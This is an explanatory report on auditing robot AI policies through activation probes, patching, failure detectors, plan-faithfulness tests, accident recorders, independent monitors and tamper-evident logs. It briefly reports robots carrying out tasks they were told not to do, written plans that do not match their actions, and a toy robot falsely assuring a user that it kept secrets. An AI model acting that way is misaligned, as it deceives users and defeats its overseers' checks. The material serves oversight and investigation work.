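A force sensor in the cup records a dangerous grip only once it happens. An auditor can't predict that grip from the policy's weights alone. The weights, the billions of numbers set by training, contain everything needed to reproduce the policy's calculations, but they are the same whether the robot picks up the cup or leaves it on the table. The activations, the temporary values that the network computes from each new image and instruction, do differ, but they have no labels showing what they represent.

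### From an image to a movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) describe how π0.5, from the US company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, two recent policies, calculate movements. In π0.5, a network with 400 million parameters turns the camera images into lists of numbers. A language model with 2.6 billion parameters combines these with the words of the instruction, layer by layer. A third network, the action expert, has 300 million parameters and uses the resulting activations to calculate a movement.

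The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in steps. In training, it gets a mixture of a demonstrated movement x₁ and random noise x₀:

x(t) = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The expert learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. If the noise for one joint is 0.9 and the demonstrated value is 0.3, the correct prediction is −0.6 for every value of t. A working robot has no demonstration, so the expert predicts the direction from the images and the instruction, and moves the random numbers a little way in that direction after each prediction.

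The policy outputs a short series of future movements. π0.5 computes 50 at a time, so an auditor connected to the policy can read the next few before the motors carry them out. This could be enough to stop a hand that is about to close too hard. But a list of joint positions doesn't show whether the robot is reaching for the cup or for the letter beside it, or what made it reach.

### What a probe can find

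Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a robot that pauses at a desk has registered the letters lying there. The auditor can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The auditor runs the policy on several hundred recordings of desks, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each recording by whether it shows letters. A program then looks for weights w and a constant b that make the score

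s = w·z + b

positive when the activations z come from a recording with letters and negative when they don't. Finally, the auditor tests the probe on desks that the program has not seen.

A real z has thousands of values, but two are enough for an example. If w = (1, 1), b = −2 and z = (3, 1), the score is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so the probe reports letters.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes like this to monitor π0.5 while it runs. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that a linear probe can also recover how a physical quantity will change if the robot carries out a proposed series of actions.

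A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using scenes of six objects. They instructed each policy to fetch a different object from the one it had learned to fetch in that scene. The new object was visible and within reach, and in the simulated scenes the policies had also handled it in training.

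In ten scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, four policies reached for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The best policy, π0.5, completed the new request only 11.5% of the time. In six real scenes, π0.5 completed it 5.8% of the time and GR00T N1.7 completed it 3.3% of the time. Yet probes could recover the requested object from the activations with high accuracy, so the new instruction was represented inside the policy but hardly affected which object the arm reached for.

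The likely reason is the training data. If every example of a scene comes with the same task, a policy can learn to infer the task from the picture. Jiang and colleagues found that the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 grouped mainly by object before the final round of training and mainly by scene after it. Instructions matter more if a scene allows several tasks. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 12% on LIBERO's Goal tasks, which all share one scene. It fell from the same rate to only 65% on the Object tasks, which each have their own scene.

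Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report that their probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every language-based policy they tested. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. A monitor built on such a probe could correctly detect that the owner had forbidden a task while the robot did it anyway.

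### Changing the activations

To find out whether a feature matters, an auditor has to change it and observe the movement. In the desk example, the auditor can subtract the part of the activations that the probe responds to:

z′ = z − (w·z ÷ w·w)·w = (3, 1) − (4 ÷ 2)·(1, 1) = (1, −1)

The probe's score drops from 2 to −2. The auditor puts z′ back into the network and lets it finish the calculation. If the pause disappears, but an equally large change in a random direction leaves the pause intact, the policy was probably using that information. If the pause remains, the result is less clear, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy.

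Activation patching, another kind of intervention, replaces activations in one run with activations saved from another. For example, the auditor runs the policy with the instruction "take the left cup" and saves the activations, then runs it on the same image with "take the right cup". The auditor then repeats the right-cup run, replacing one layer's activations with those saved from the left-cup run. If the predicted movement shifts towards the left cup, that layer carries information that affects the choice.

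Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at 10,000 moments sampled from recordings of ten LIBERO tasks. Reversing a direction or deleting the instruction had a strong effect. Rephrasing it or naming an object that wasn't there had a much weaker one. They compared predicted movements with recorded demonstrations and did not let the policies control an arm, so their results show where language enters the calculation but not whether the robot would have followed the instruction.

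Patching each layer separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimates closely matched the exact results for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. An auditor who uses this shortcut needs to check it against exact patching for every new policy.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered policies by changing individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total, and the researchers identified the words that each list made most likely. They then selected 10 or 20 neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a chosen value.

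Researchers tested OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, on ten simulated LIBERO tasks. Intervening on the "fast" neurons made the arm's hand move 28% further on average than intervening on the "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from slightly negative to large. They also tested π0-FAST, another policy, on two tasks with a real UR5 arm, running each setting ten times. The "low" neurons kept the arm lower and the "slow" neurons reduced its speed, but the results for "high" and "fast" resembled those without intervention.

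The speed result is limited because the arm never physically slowed down. To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers had the arm carry out only the unsteered commands and calculated the steered ones alongside. The policies had also trained on all the tasks in both experiments, so it is unclear whether the same neurons would work on unseen tasks.

Grant and colleagues replaced far more of the calculation. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it ran with a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5's commands then resembled those of the recorded task in 99.6% of cases, excluding near ties. For GR00T N1.5, the figure was 57% when they compared commands but only 7% when they compared the hand's speed and direction.

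They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm that had trained on seven tasks, swapping activations between two of them. The arm performed the task the activations came from in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random changes of the same size, it did so in 1 of 48.

When the researchers moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 runs. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions. But they had overwritten every action position in what appear to be the last two of the expert's 18 layers with recorded activations, so the new image had almost no chance to affect the result. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position. The experiment shows that these activations are enough to produce the movement, but not that the policy ignores where objects are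 in normal use.

### Detecting failure from activations

An auditor may not need to understand every feature if the activations can give a warning in time. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads the policy's last layer during a task. The researchers record runs of several tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure. They train a small network to give every moment a score between 0 and 1, and add up the scores as the run proceeds. For example, if the threshold is 1, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 set off the alarm at the fourth moment, when the total rises from 0.4 to 1.3.

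The real threshold changes over the course of a run. The researchers set it from successful runs so that no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%, would cause a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so it may not hold for new tasks.

Some tasks were kept out of training to test how well the detector worked on them. The table shows the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

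| Policy and simulator | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | Result on training tasks | Result on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 7 | 3 | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 7 | 3 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO | 7 | 3 | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 3 per robot | 1 per robot | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Average | | | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The best competing method averaged 73.9% on unseen tasks. On a real Franka arm running π0-FAST, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. The detector again did better than the other methods.

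The result is good evidence that activations contain signs of failure that carry over between tasks. But with an average of 78%, the detector still ranks more than one pair in five in the wrong order. The percentages are also based on the highest score from the entire run, so they don't show how early a warning comes. In two of the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. The total can only rise, so a failed run that continues until time runs out could score higher just for being longer. An auditor should therefore compare runs of equal length.

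SAFE detects failure at the assigned task, not hidden behaviour. A robot that fetches the cup and photographs the letters on the way has succeeded at the task. An auditor could train a similar detector to recognise the photographing, but would need labelled examples of it, which a maker that wanted to hide the function would be unlikely to supply.

### When the robot writes out a plan

Some policies write a plan in ordinary language before they act. DeepThinkVLA, for example, produces a few sentences about the scene and the next step before each group of ten movements. A person can read this text much more easily than activations, but the movements may not depend on it. Researchers can test this by changing the plan while keeping the image the same.

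In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA on the ten LIBERO Goal tasks. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the plan or both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 simulated runs, and success means completing the original task.

| Instruction | Written plan | Success |
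|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Wrong objects | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the policy was given a wrong instruction, inserting a correct plan raised success by 48 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The movements therefore depend partly on the plan. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points from the normal success rate, and the actual gap was 38. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the policy directly, or the conflict between the instruction and the plan may have disrupted it. The way they inserted the plan also duplicated some formatting markers, which could have changed the size of the effect.

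*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for the same policy. In 100 simulated runs, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own plan, 90% with gibberish instead, and 91% with no plan. These differences are too small to show that gibberish helps, but they don't suggest that the policy needs a sensible plan.

The paper also compared the gripper's movements with the plan. When the plan mentioned grasping or releasing, the fingers moved that way 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and barely moved the other 76%. Much of that 76% may be harmless, because a plan to pick up a cup can come well before the fingers need to close. The opposite movements are harder to excuse. After a plan to release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

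The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. In an earlier run across all four LIBERO task sets, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names in the plan lowered performance by 19 points on the Goal tasks but only 3 to 6 on the others, where the scene provides more clues. The average loss was about 8 points, just outside the range that Karnik and colleagues estimated when they changed object names, which ran from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Other differences between the experiments probably matter too.

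Policies also differ in how much correcting their written reasoning changes what they do. Karnik and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, in a case where it planned to accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When they substituted a plan to stop, the predicted path slowed towards a stop. They then built a program that detects and corrects faulty plans as the model writes them. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's descriptions of what it was holding from 69% to 90%, but its success rate stayed at about 78% over 1,509 runs. Those runs varied lighting, textures and surrounding objects but did not introduce new tasks.

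*Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's plan and the outcome of its actions a faithfulness gap, and traces most task failures to the part of the policy that carries out the plan. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap in training by rewarding plans that match the scene and follow logically from step to step. They report that their policy responded to rare situations 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative. But the reward depends on the quality of the text, and a plan can be accurate and coherent without causing the movement. An auditor would still have to alter the plan and check whether the arm moves differently.

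### The dispute over access

Karnik's plan monitor needs only the camera images and the written plan. SAFE needs activations from the last layer, and interventions require permission to overwrite values inside the policy while it runs. An owner with only black-box access can't use any of these methods unless the robot displays its plan, in which case the owner can use the plan monitor.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside assessors should have more access to general-purpose AI models, because a model's internals may reveal a weakness or hidden trigger that no test happens to activate. They cite precedents such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets auditors of very large online platforms examine source code.

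The robot experiments support a more modest version of this argument. Jiang and colleagues changed only the instruction, which an owner could do at home, and discovered that policies fetched the wrong object. Access to the activations then helped them explain the failure, because they could rule out that the instruction had been lost on its way into the policy. None of these experiments found a function that a maker had deliberately hidden.

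Makers object that outside access puts trade secrets at risk. Waymo already uses this argument to withhold its intervention figures, and a policy's weights are more valuable than those figures because a competitor could run them. Tlaie and Farrell take the risk of theft seriously and expect governments to be among the attackers. The weights would be easy to copy. At two bytes each, the roughly 3.3 billion parameters of π0.5 take up about 6.6 GB and fit on a memory stick. The objection is weaker for a policy that runs on the robot, because every customer already has a copy, even if it is encrypted.

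An auditor could inspect the policy on the maker's premises, using the company's computers and leaving with only the results. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this approach but consider it currently unfeasible. Another option, which they call "de facto white-box" access, is a restricted tool that lets the auditor run almost any test on the policy without copying its weights. For example, the auditor could submit 20 recordings of desks, instruct the tool to remove the policy's feature for letters, and receive the movements the policy would have made. Protected hardware and confidentiality agreements could further reduce the risk of leaks.

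Such a tool is useful only if the auditor can choose the recordings, write the tests and see individual results. If the company returns only averages, the auditor could miss one alarming movement among thousands of normal ones. The auditor also needs proof that the inspected weights are the ones in customers' robots. As a partial check, the auditor could record the camera images, instruction and joint positions from a purchased robot and feed them to the policy behind the tool. If the weights match, the policy and the robot should produce nearly the same movement when given the same random starting numbers.

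## What should a robot record for investigators?

An auditor can rerun a robot's policy after an accident only if the robot stored the camera images, instruction and joint positions from that moment. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an ethical black box, similar to an aircraft flight recorder, which logs sensor data, actuator commands and control decisions. They call it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to use robots among people without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that large aircraft have had flight recorders since 1958 and that modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of data. The paper also contains the first draft of an open standard for robot recorders.

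### The 2022 draft standard

The draft covers social robots, meaning service robots designed to interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. It stores three types of record:

- one description of the robot, with its name, its maker and the contact details of a responsible person
- one summary of the stored data, with the number of records and the times of the oldest and newest
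- many robot data records, which cover what the robot sensed, decided and did

Every record has a date, a time, a length, a series of labelled fields and a checksum, a short number that helps detect damaged data. In a robot data record, the fields include *batL*, which holds the battery level, and *decC*, which holds a numbered decision and the reason for it. In the paper's sample record, a small wheeled robot turns left, and *decC* contains decision number 20 and the reason "obstacle detected".

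By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and a camera picture about every 10 seconds. It stores commands and replies whenever they occur. Once the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest one.

Figure's robot computes 200 sets of joint targets a second, so a recorder that saves one record every two seconds would capture one set in 400. A dangerous grip lasting 0.3 seconds would have a 15% chance (0.3 ÷ 2) of coinciding with a record. The recorder could avoid missing such grips by also storing the highest force since the previous record, which would add little data.

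Storage space is not the obstacle to recording camera pictures, since a 64 GB memory card would hold 12 days of them from one camera at one picture every 10 seconds. A sample picture in the draft takes up 307,200 bytes, which doubles when the recorder writes it as hexadecimal text, so a day's 8,640 pictures would take up about 5.3 GB.

The draft's greatest weakness is that the only compulsory fields in its robot data records are bookkeeping ones, such as the time and the checksum. Sensor readings, motor positions, commands and decisions are all optional, so a recorder could comply while storing nothing useful to an investigator.

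Even with every optional field filled in, the draft covers the five claims of an audit unevenly. It covers sensing well. It records the robot's version number, but not a hash of the software that was running. It records the text of a command but not the sender, so an owner and a remote expert could look the same in the log. It records whether the Wi-Fi is connected, but not what the robot transmitted. Makers can add their own fields, but investigators can't count on them to do so.

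A standard for humanoids should require all of these. If the policy starts each movement from random numbers, as π0.5 does, the recorder should store those numbers too, because investigators need them to reproduce the movement exactly.

The reason for a decision is harder to record. If a program uses hand-written rules, the recorder can store the rule that applied, but a learned policy has no such rule. The policy may write out a plan, but the experiments with DeepThinkVLA showed that a robot's movements can differ from its written plan. Investigators should therefore test any recorded reason.

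### A call for help in the log

Suppose a woman falls at home and calls out to her care robot, which drives past the open door without stopping. This invented log uses the draft's fields:

| Time | Field | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:30 | *wifi* | Not connected |
| 14:05:31 | *micI* (microphone) | Three-second sound clip |
| 14:05:34 | *txtC* (text of a command) | "help me please" |
| 14:05:34 | *decC* (decision and reason) | 0031: no matching task |
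| 14:05:36 | *actV* (motor positions) | Wheels turning, towards the kitchen |

The log shows most of what happened. The microphone picked up the call, the speech software transcribed it correctly, and the robot chose decision 31 and drove on. If the maker had left out the two optional fields for sound and commands, an investigator could not have told whether the robot missed the call or ignored it.

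The cause is less certain. The missing Wi-Fi connection is an obvious possible cause, because the robot may need a server to interpret requests. Or the maker may have forgotten to include "help me please" among the phrases that trigger an emergency call. To find out, an investigator can play the sound clip to an identical robot with a working connection. If that robot also chooses decision 31, the lost connection did not cause the decision. If it calls for help, the lost connection probably contributed.

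In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of events and link two events only if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. The graph can also include things that should have happened but didn't.

The paper applies the method to its fictional care robot. The black box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the smart home's central hub, and that its camera and other sensors were producing faulty data. It has no record of the fall. The investigators needed an interview to explain the faulty data. A cleaner had already told them that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week, which probably damaged the sensors.

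The woman had also forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet. The investigators find that wearing it would not have helped, because it contacts the robot through the same hub. The paper's main recommendation is therefore to give the robot a backup connection over the mobile network. The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so the example explains the method without testing it.

### A staged exoskeleton accident

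RoboTIPS, a British research project, gave the method a harder test by staging mock accidents with real robots and human witnesses. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps people lift things. Volunteers acted out the accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024.

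In the story, a warehouse worker, Paul, wears the exoskeleton and gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the robot's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes alone. Another supervisor finds him unconscious after a box hit his face. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding, while a senior manager suspects that he was upset and made a wrong movement.

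Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot in advance. Two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton and interviewed Paul, Mike, the other supervisor, the manager, a paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer. Then they examined the log.

The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six described the activity of Paul's arm muscles and the resulting control decisions, and the other six the position, turning force and temperature of the exoskeleton's two elbows. The muscle sensor data were missing because of a fault that day.

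The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. The investigators had low confidence in this because of the missing muscle data. In addition, the recorder measured only the elbows, so Paul could have pushed from the shoulder or leaned into Mike without leaving much of a trace.

The log was far more useful for the second accident. All the values dropped to zero when Paul fell, which pointed to a complete loss of power and supported his account over the manager's. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed, and they were right. The staging team had disconnected it, which the log alone could not have shown.

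Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but later in the paper they accept that a recorder fault could also produce a row of zeros. They therefore recommend a heartbeat, a regular entry that shows the robot is switched on and working.

A recorder with its own power supply would also help, because it could keep recording after the robot lost power. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes one for hospital transport robots, a small separate computer that logs the robot's internal messages. But its filters can discard readings that have hardly changed, so an investigator would need the filter settings to know whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened.

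The exoskeleton's investigators had trouble understanding some of the data and wanted a tool that could plot or replay it. They also thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

The RoboTIPS accidents were staged. No second team investigated Paul's accident without the log, so the exercise can't show how much a recorder improves an investigation. The people involved weren't fully independent either. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had helped write the investigation framework, and a co-author of the exoskeleton paper played the manufacturer's representative.

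### What cars record

Many cars already have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The UN regulation on these recorders (available on EUR-Lex) does not cover the vehicle's identity, its location, information about the driver, or the date and time. Omitting these details protects drivers' privacy, but investigators then need other evidence to link the data to a particular crash.

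A separate recorder tracks whether the human or the automated system was driving. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that can keep in lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, defines the recorder's purpose as establishing how the system and the driver interacted. The recorder logs events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, beginning an emergency manoeuvre or suffering a severe failure. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 added entries about lane changes. Governments amended the regulation again in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2025), a page in a database of vehicle rules.

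A UN forum adopted international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules require a recorder to log when the driving system switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back on a safer action. The recorder must also store a continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision or similar trigger. A correction to one of the drafts, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

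| Recorder | When it stores data | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Around a crash | How the car was moving |
| Recorder under Regulation 157 | When control changes or a listed event occurs | Whether the system or the driver was in control |
| Recorder for driverless vehicles | At listed events, with a continuous series around triggers | Also what the vehicle's sensors registered around the trigger |
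| Draft ethical black box | At regular intervals and at every command | Commands, movements and decisions, if the maker includes them |

Suppose an automated car brakes hard on a clear road and the car behind runs into it. A log entry shows that the automated system was active, so the driver was not in control. But the system may have wrongly classified a shadow as a pedestrian, or braked correctly for an animal that then ran off. A remote worker could also have given it bad advice, as happened with the Waymo car that passed a school bus. Camera images could confirm that there was an animal, but they could not show how the software classified the shadow. To show that, the recorder would have to store the objects the software detected and the action it chose.

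GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's experts saw the recorder's main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, although others could use the data to decide who is liable.

Some companies already think the rules require too much. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement by the European association of car suppliers, warns that excessive data retention would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. The objection has some merit for a car with many cameras but is weaker for a household robot that keeps a few pictures a minute on its own memory card.

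### Transparency for different people

A recorder mainly serves investigators. A guest who wonders whether the robot is filming needs an immediate answer and can't read a log. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that lets an assessor measure transparency separately for five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The engineering association IEEE published the final version, IEEE 7001, in March 2022.

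For each group, the standard defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 3 for users, the owner can ask the robot to explain what it has just done. At level 4, the owner can also ask what it would do in a given situation. This comes closer to explaining a cause because the owner can change one condition at a time, for example by asking whether the robot would still drive past if the Wi-Fi worked. The answer is still only the robot's own account, so an auditor would have to check it by putting the robot in that situation.

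Each group has its own level, so a good score for one can't hide a bad score for another. For example, a robot could have an excellent recorder for investigators but give bystanders no sign that it is recording them. Assessors can apply the levels to an existing robot, and a buyer such as a hospital could specify a minimum level for each group before ordering.

### A monitor outside the robot's control

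A robot's own recorder depends on what the robot reports. The August 2026 preprint *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* proposes an Independent Conformance Monitor, a separate component that checks a machine's behaviour against a reference and produces evidence of the result. The monitor is meant for mobile robots in factories, including humanoids. The preprint sets out eleven requirements for it, each with a procedure that an outsider can use to check whether a monitor complies.

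The preprint also derives three constraints. The monitor is too slow to be part of any loop that controls the robot's reactions. Calibration limits the smallest deviation it can detect, however many readings it averages. And if it learns its reference while the robot is still starting up, a check can silently stop working.

An invented example shows how all three could affect a monitor that estimates grip force from motor current. The robot should grip with 12 newtons, and the monitor reports a violation if the estimate exceeds the reference by more than 4. Random noise shifts a single estimate by about 2 newtons. Averaging n readings reduces the noise to

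2 ÷ √n newtons,

so 100 readings reduce it to 0.2 and 10,000 reduce it to 0.02. But if faulty calibration makes every estimate 0.5 newtons too high, the average is 0.5 newtons too high as well. The monitor could not reliably detect a real deviation of 0.3 newtons after any number of readings.

A monitor that needs 100 readings, taken at 100 a second, needs a full second to collect them. A hand that closes in 0.2 seconds has finished by then, so the monitor can record a dangerous grip but can't prevent it.

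Suppose the monitor sets its reference just after the robot is switched on. The joints are cold and stiff, so the motors need more current and the monitor estimates 18 newtons when the true grip is 12. It then reports a violation only above 22. After the robot warms up, a grip of 21 newtons goes unreported, and the record looks normal. An auditor could catch this by making the warm robot grip too hard and checking that the monitor reports it.

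The preprint has not been peer reviewed and offers no empirical validation. Its constraints are plausible, and its warning about start-up is useful for any monitor that learns what is normal from the robot itself. It is unclear whether the monitor would work on a humanoid. A factory robot may repeat the same lift all day, which gives the monitor a clear reference. A household robot constantly does new things, so anyone writing its reference would face the same problem as someone writing a test contract.

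### The conversations of 68,000 toy robots

A recorder that helps an investigator reconstruct an accident also stores a detailed account of the people in the room. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) describes how such data was exposed at Energize Lab, a Chinese maker of small talking robots. According to an investigation by The Verge, Sammy Azdoufal, who had earlier found the flaw in DJI's robot vacuums, could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet.

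Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* draws on Azdoufal's own report and gives a lower figure, about 8.3 million. Neither article explains the difference. Both describe profiles that the company's software built from the conversations, including more than 31,000 of children. The software produced these every night, and their 24 categories of information included names, ages, addresses and family relationships.

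A reporter from The Verge bought one of the robots and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether it shared what it heard, the robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

The company had also kept short sound recordings and photographs of children at public web addresses. Its privacy policy promised to delete sound as soon as the system had processed it, according to Clubic's French news article *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*. Energize Lab later apologised and said it had closed outside access and suspended the robots' long-term memory, according to TGRT Haber's Turkish report *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*.

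According to a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, staff working for US senators found a similar case in another toy robot, the Miko 3. They recorded the toy's network traffic and found that its maker had left what appeared to be all of its spoken replies open to the public. There were thousands of these replies, perhaps tens of thousands. They included only the robot's side of the conversations, but a reply can reveal a lot about the question.

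Although neither company was running an accident recorder, the draft ethical black box has fields for the same kinds of data, including commands, replies, sound and pictures. A poorly protected recorder in every humanoid could therefore cause the same harm on a larger scale and expose video of people's homes.

Azdoufal could also change what the robots remembered and how they answered. After an accident, an investigator could have relied on memories that an intruder had written, so a recorder also needs protection against tampering.

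### Ways to record less and protect more

The simplest safeguard is to keep recordings on the robot and overwrite them quickly. If each Energize Lab robot had stored only its last half hour, with no copy on a server, Azdoufal would not have found millions of conversations in one place. But half an hour is too short for some accidents. If a woman falls at two o'clock and her neighbour finds her at five, the robot will already have overwritten its recording of the fall. The investigators in Winfield's story needed 24 hours of data to see that the connection had been failing repeatedly.

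A recorder could keep different data for different lengths of time, such as a month for decisions, faults and connection losses but only ten minutes for pictures and sound. Investigators could then look for patterns of failure without the robot storing a month of video. The remaining data would still be sensitive, since wheel movements can reveal when people get up and which rooms they use.

Event triggers can keep important recordings from being overwritten. Suppose a trigger preserves 14 seconds of video, as in the rules for driverless vehicles, and goes off by mistake 20 times a day. The robot would keep 280 seconds of unnecessary video a day, about 0.3% of what continuous storage would keep.

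A robot that saves recordings only when it detects an event will lose the events it fails to detect. If a care robot's fall detector fails, the robot won't save the recording of the fall, which is the one investigators need most. The robot should therefore have other triggers for saving data, which could include someone pressing a button, a person not answering a reminder, or a lost connection. None of these would catch a robot that secretly photographs letters on a desk, because the robot wouldn't register that as an event. To find hidden functions, an auditor needs a continuous record of at least which sensors are in use and what data the robot sends.

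Encryption on the robot protects the recordings if someone steals the memory card or breaks into the maker's server. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private key that decrypts it is kept elsewhere. But this protects only the recorder's copy. Energize Lab's robots sent speech to the company's servers, where it had to be readable to produce an answer, so an encrypted recorder would not have protected the transcripts stored there.

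Somebody also has to hold the private key. If only the maker has it, the family again depends on the maker's goodwill. If only the owner has it, a landlord could use the robot to spy on a tenant, or an owner who caused an accident could refuse to open the log.

Splitting the key avoids giving any one of them that power. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a line. Take the key 7 and the line

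f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The owner gets f(1) = 10, the maker gets f(2) = 13 and an independent investigator gets f(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their two points and find f(0) = 7. Nobody can work out f(0) from one share, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Real systems use much larger numbers and a type of arithmetic that prevents guessing.

If any two of the three key shares can open the log, the owner and the investigator can open it even if the maker refuses. The log also remains readable if one share is lost. If each share has a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing access to the log is about 0.7%, compared with about 14% if opening it required all three shares.

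Splitting a key can't restrict what people do with a recording after they open it. A separate key for every hour would at least limit an investigator to the hours around the accident. Guests and cleaners would still hold no share of the key, so the owner and the maker could agree to open a recording of them without asking them.

Someone both sides trust should hold the investigator's share of the data. Air accident investigators could be a model, because many countries legally bar others from using the information they collect to punish people or pursue legal claims. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues were still asking whom a family should call to investigate a robot in a private home.

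## How can an outsider know that a log or software version is genuine?

After an accident, an investigator has to find out whether anyone has changed the robot's log. Encryption doesn't show that the log is genuine, because a maker that encrypts its logs can encrypt a false entry too. The maker may also hand over a harmless program for inspection instead of the one the robot was running.

### A chain of three entries

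A recorder can protect its log by linking the entries with hashes. It computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

A toy hash function, much simpler than a real one, can show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 11 times the recorded grip force and keeps the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

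| Entry | Grip | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 N | 7 × 0 + 11 × 12 = 132 | 32 |
| 2 | 21 N | 7 × 32 + 11 × 21 = 455 | 55 |
| 3 | 13 N | 7 × 55 + 11 × 13 = 528 | 28 |

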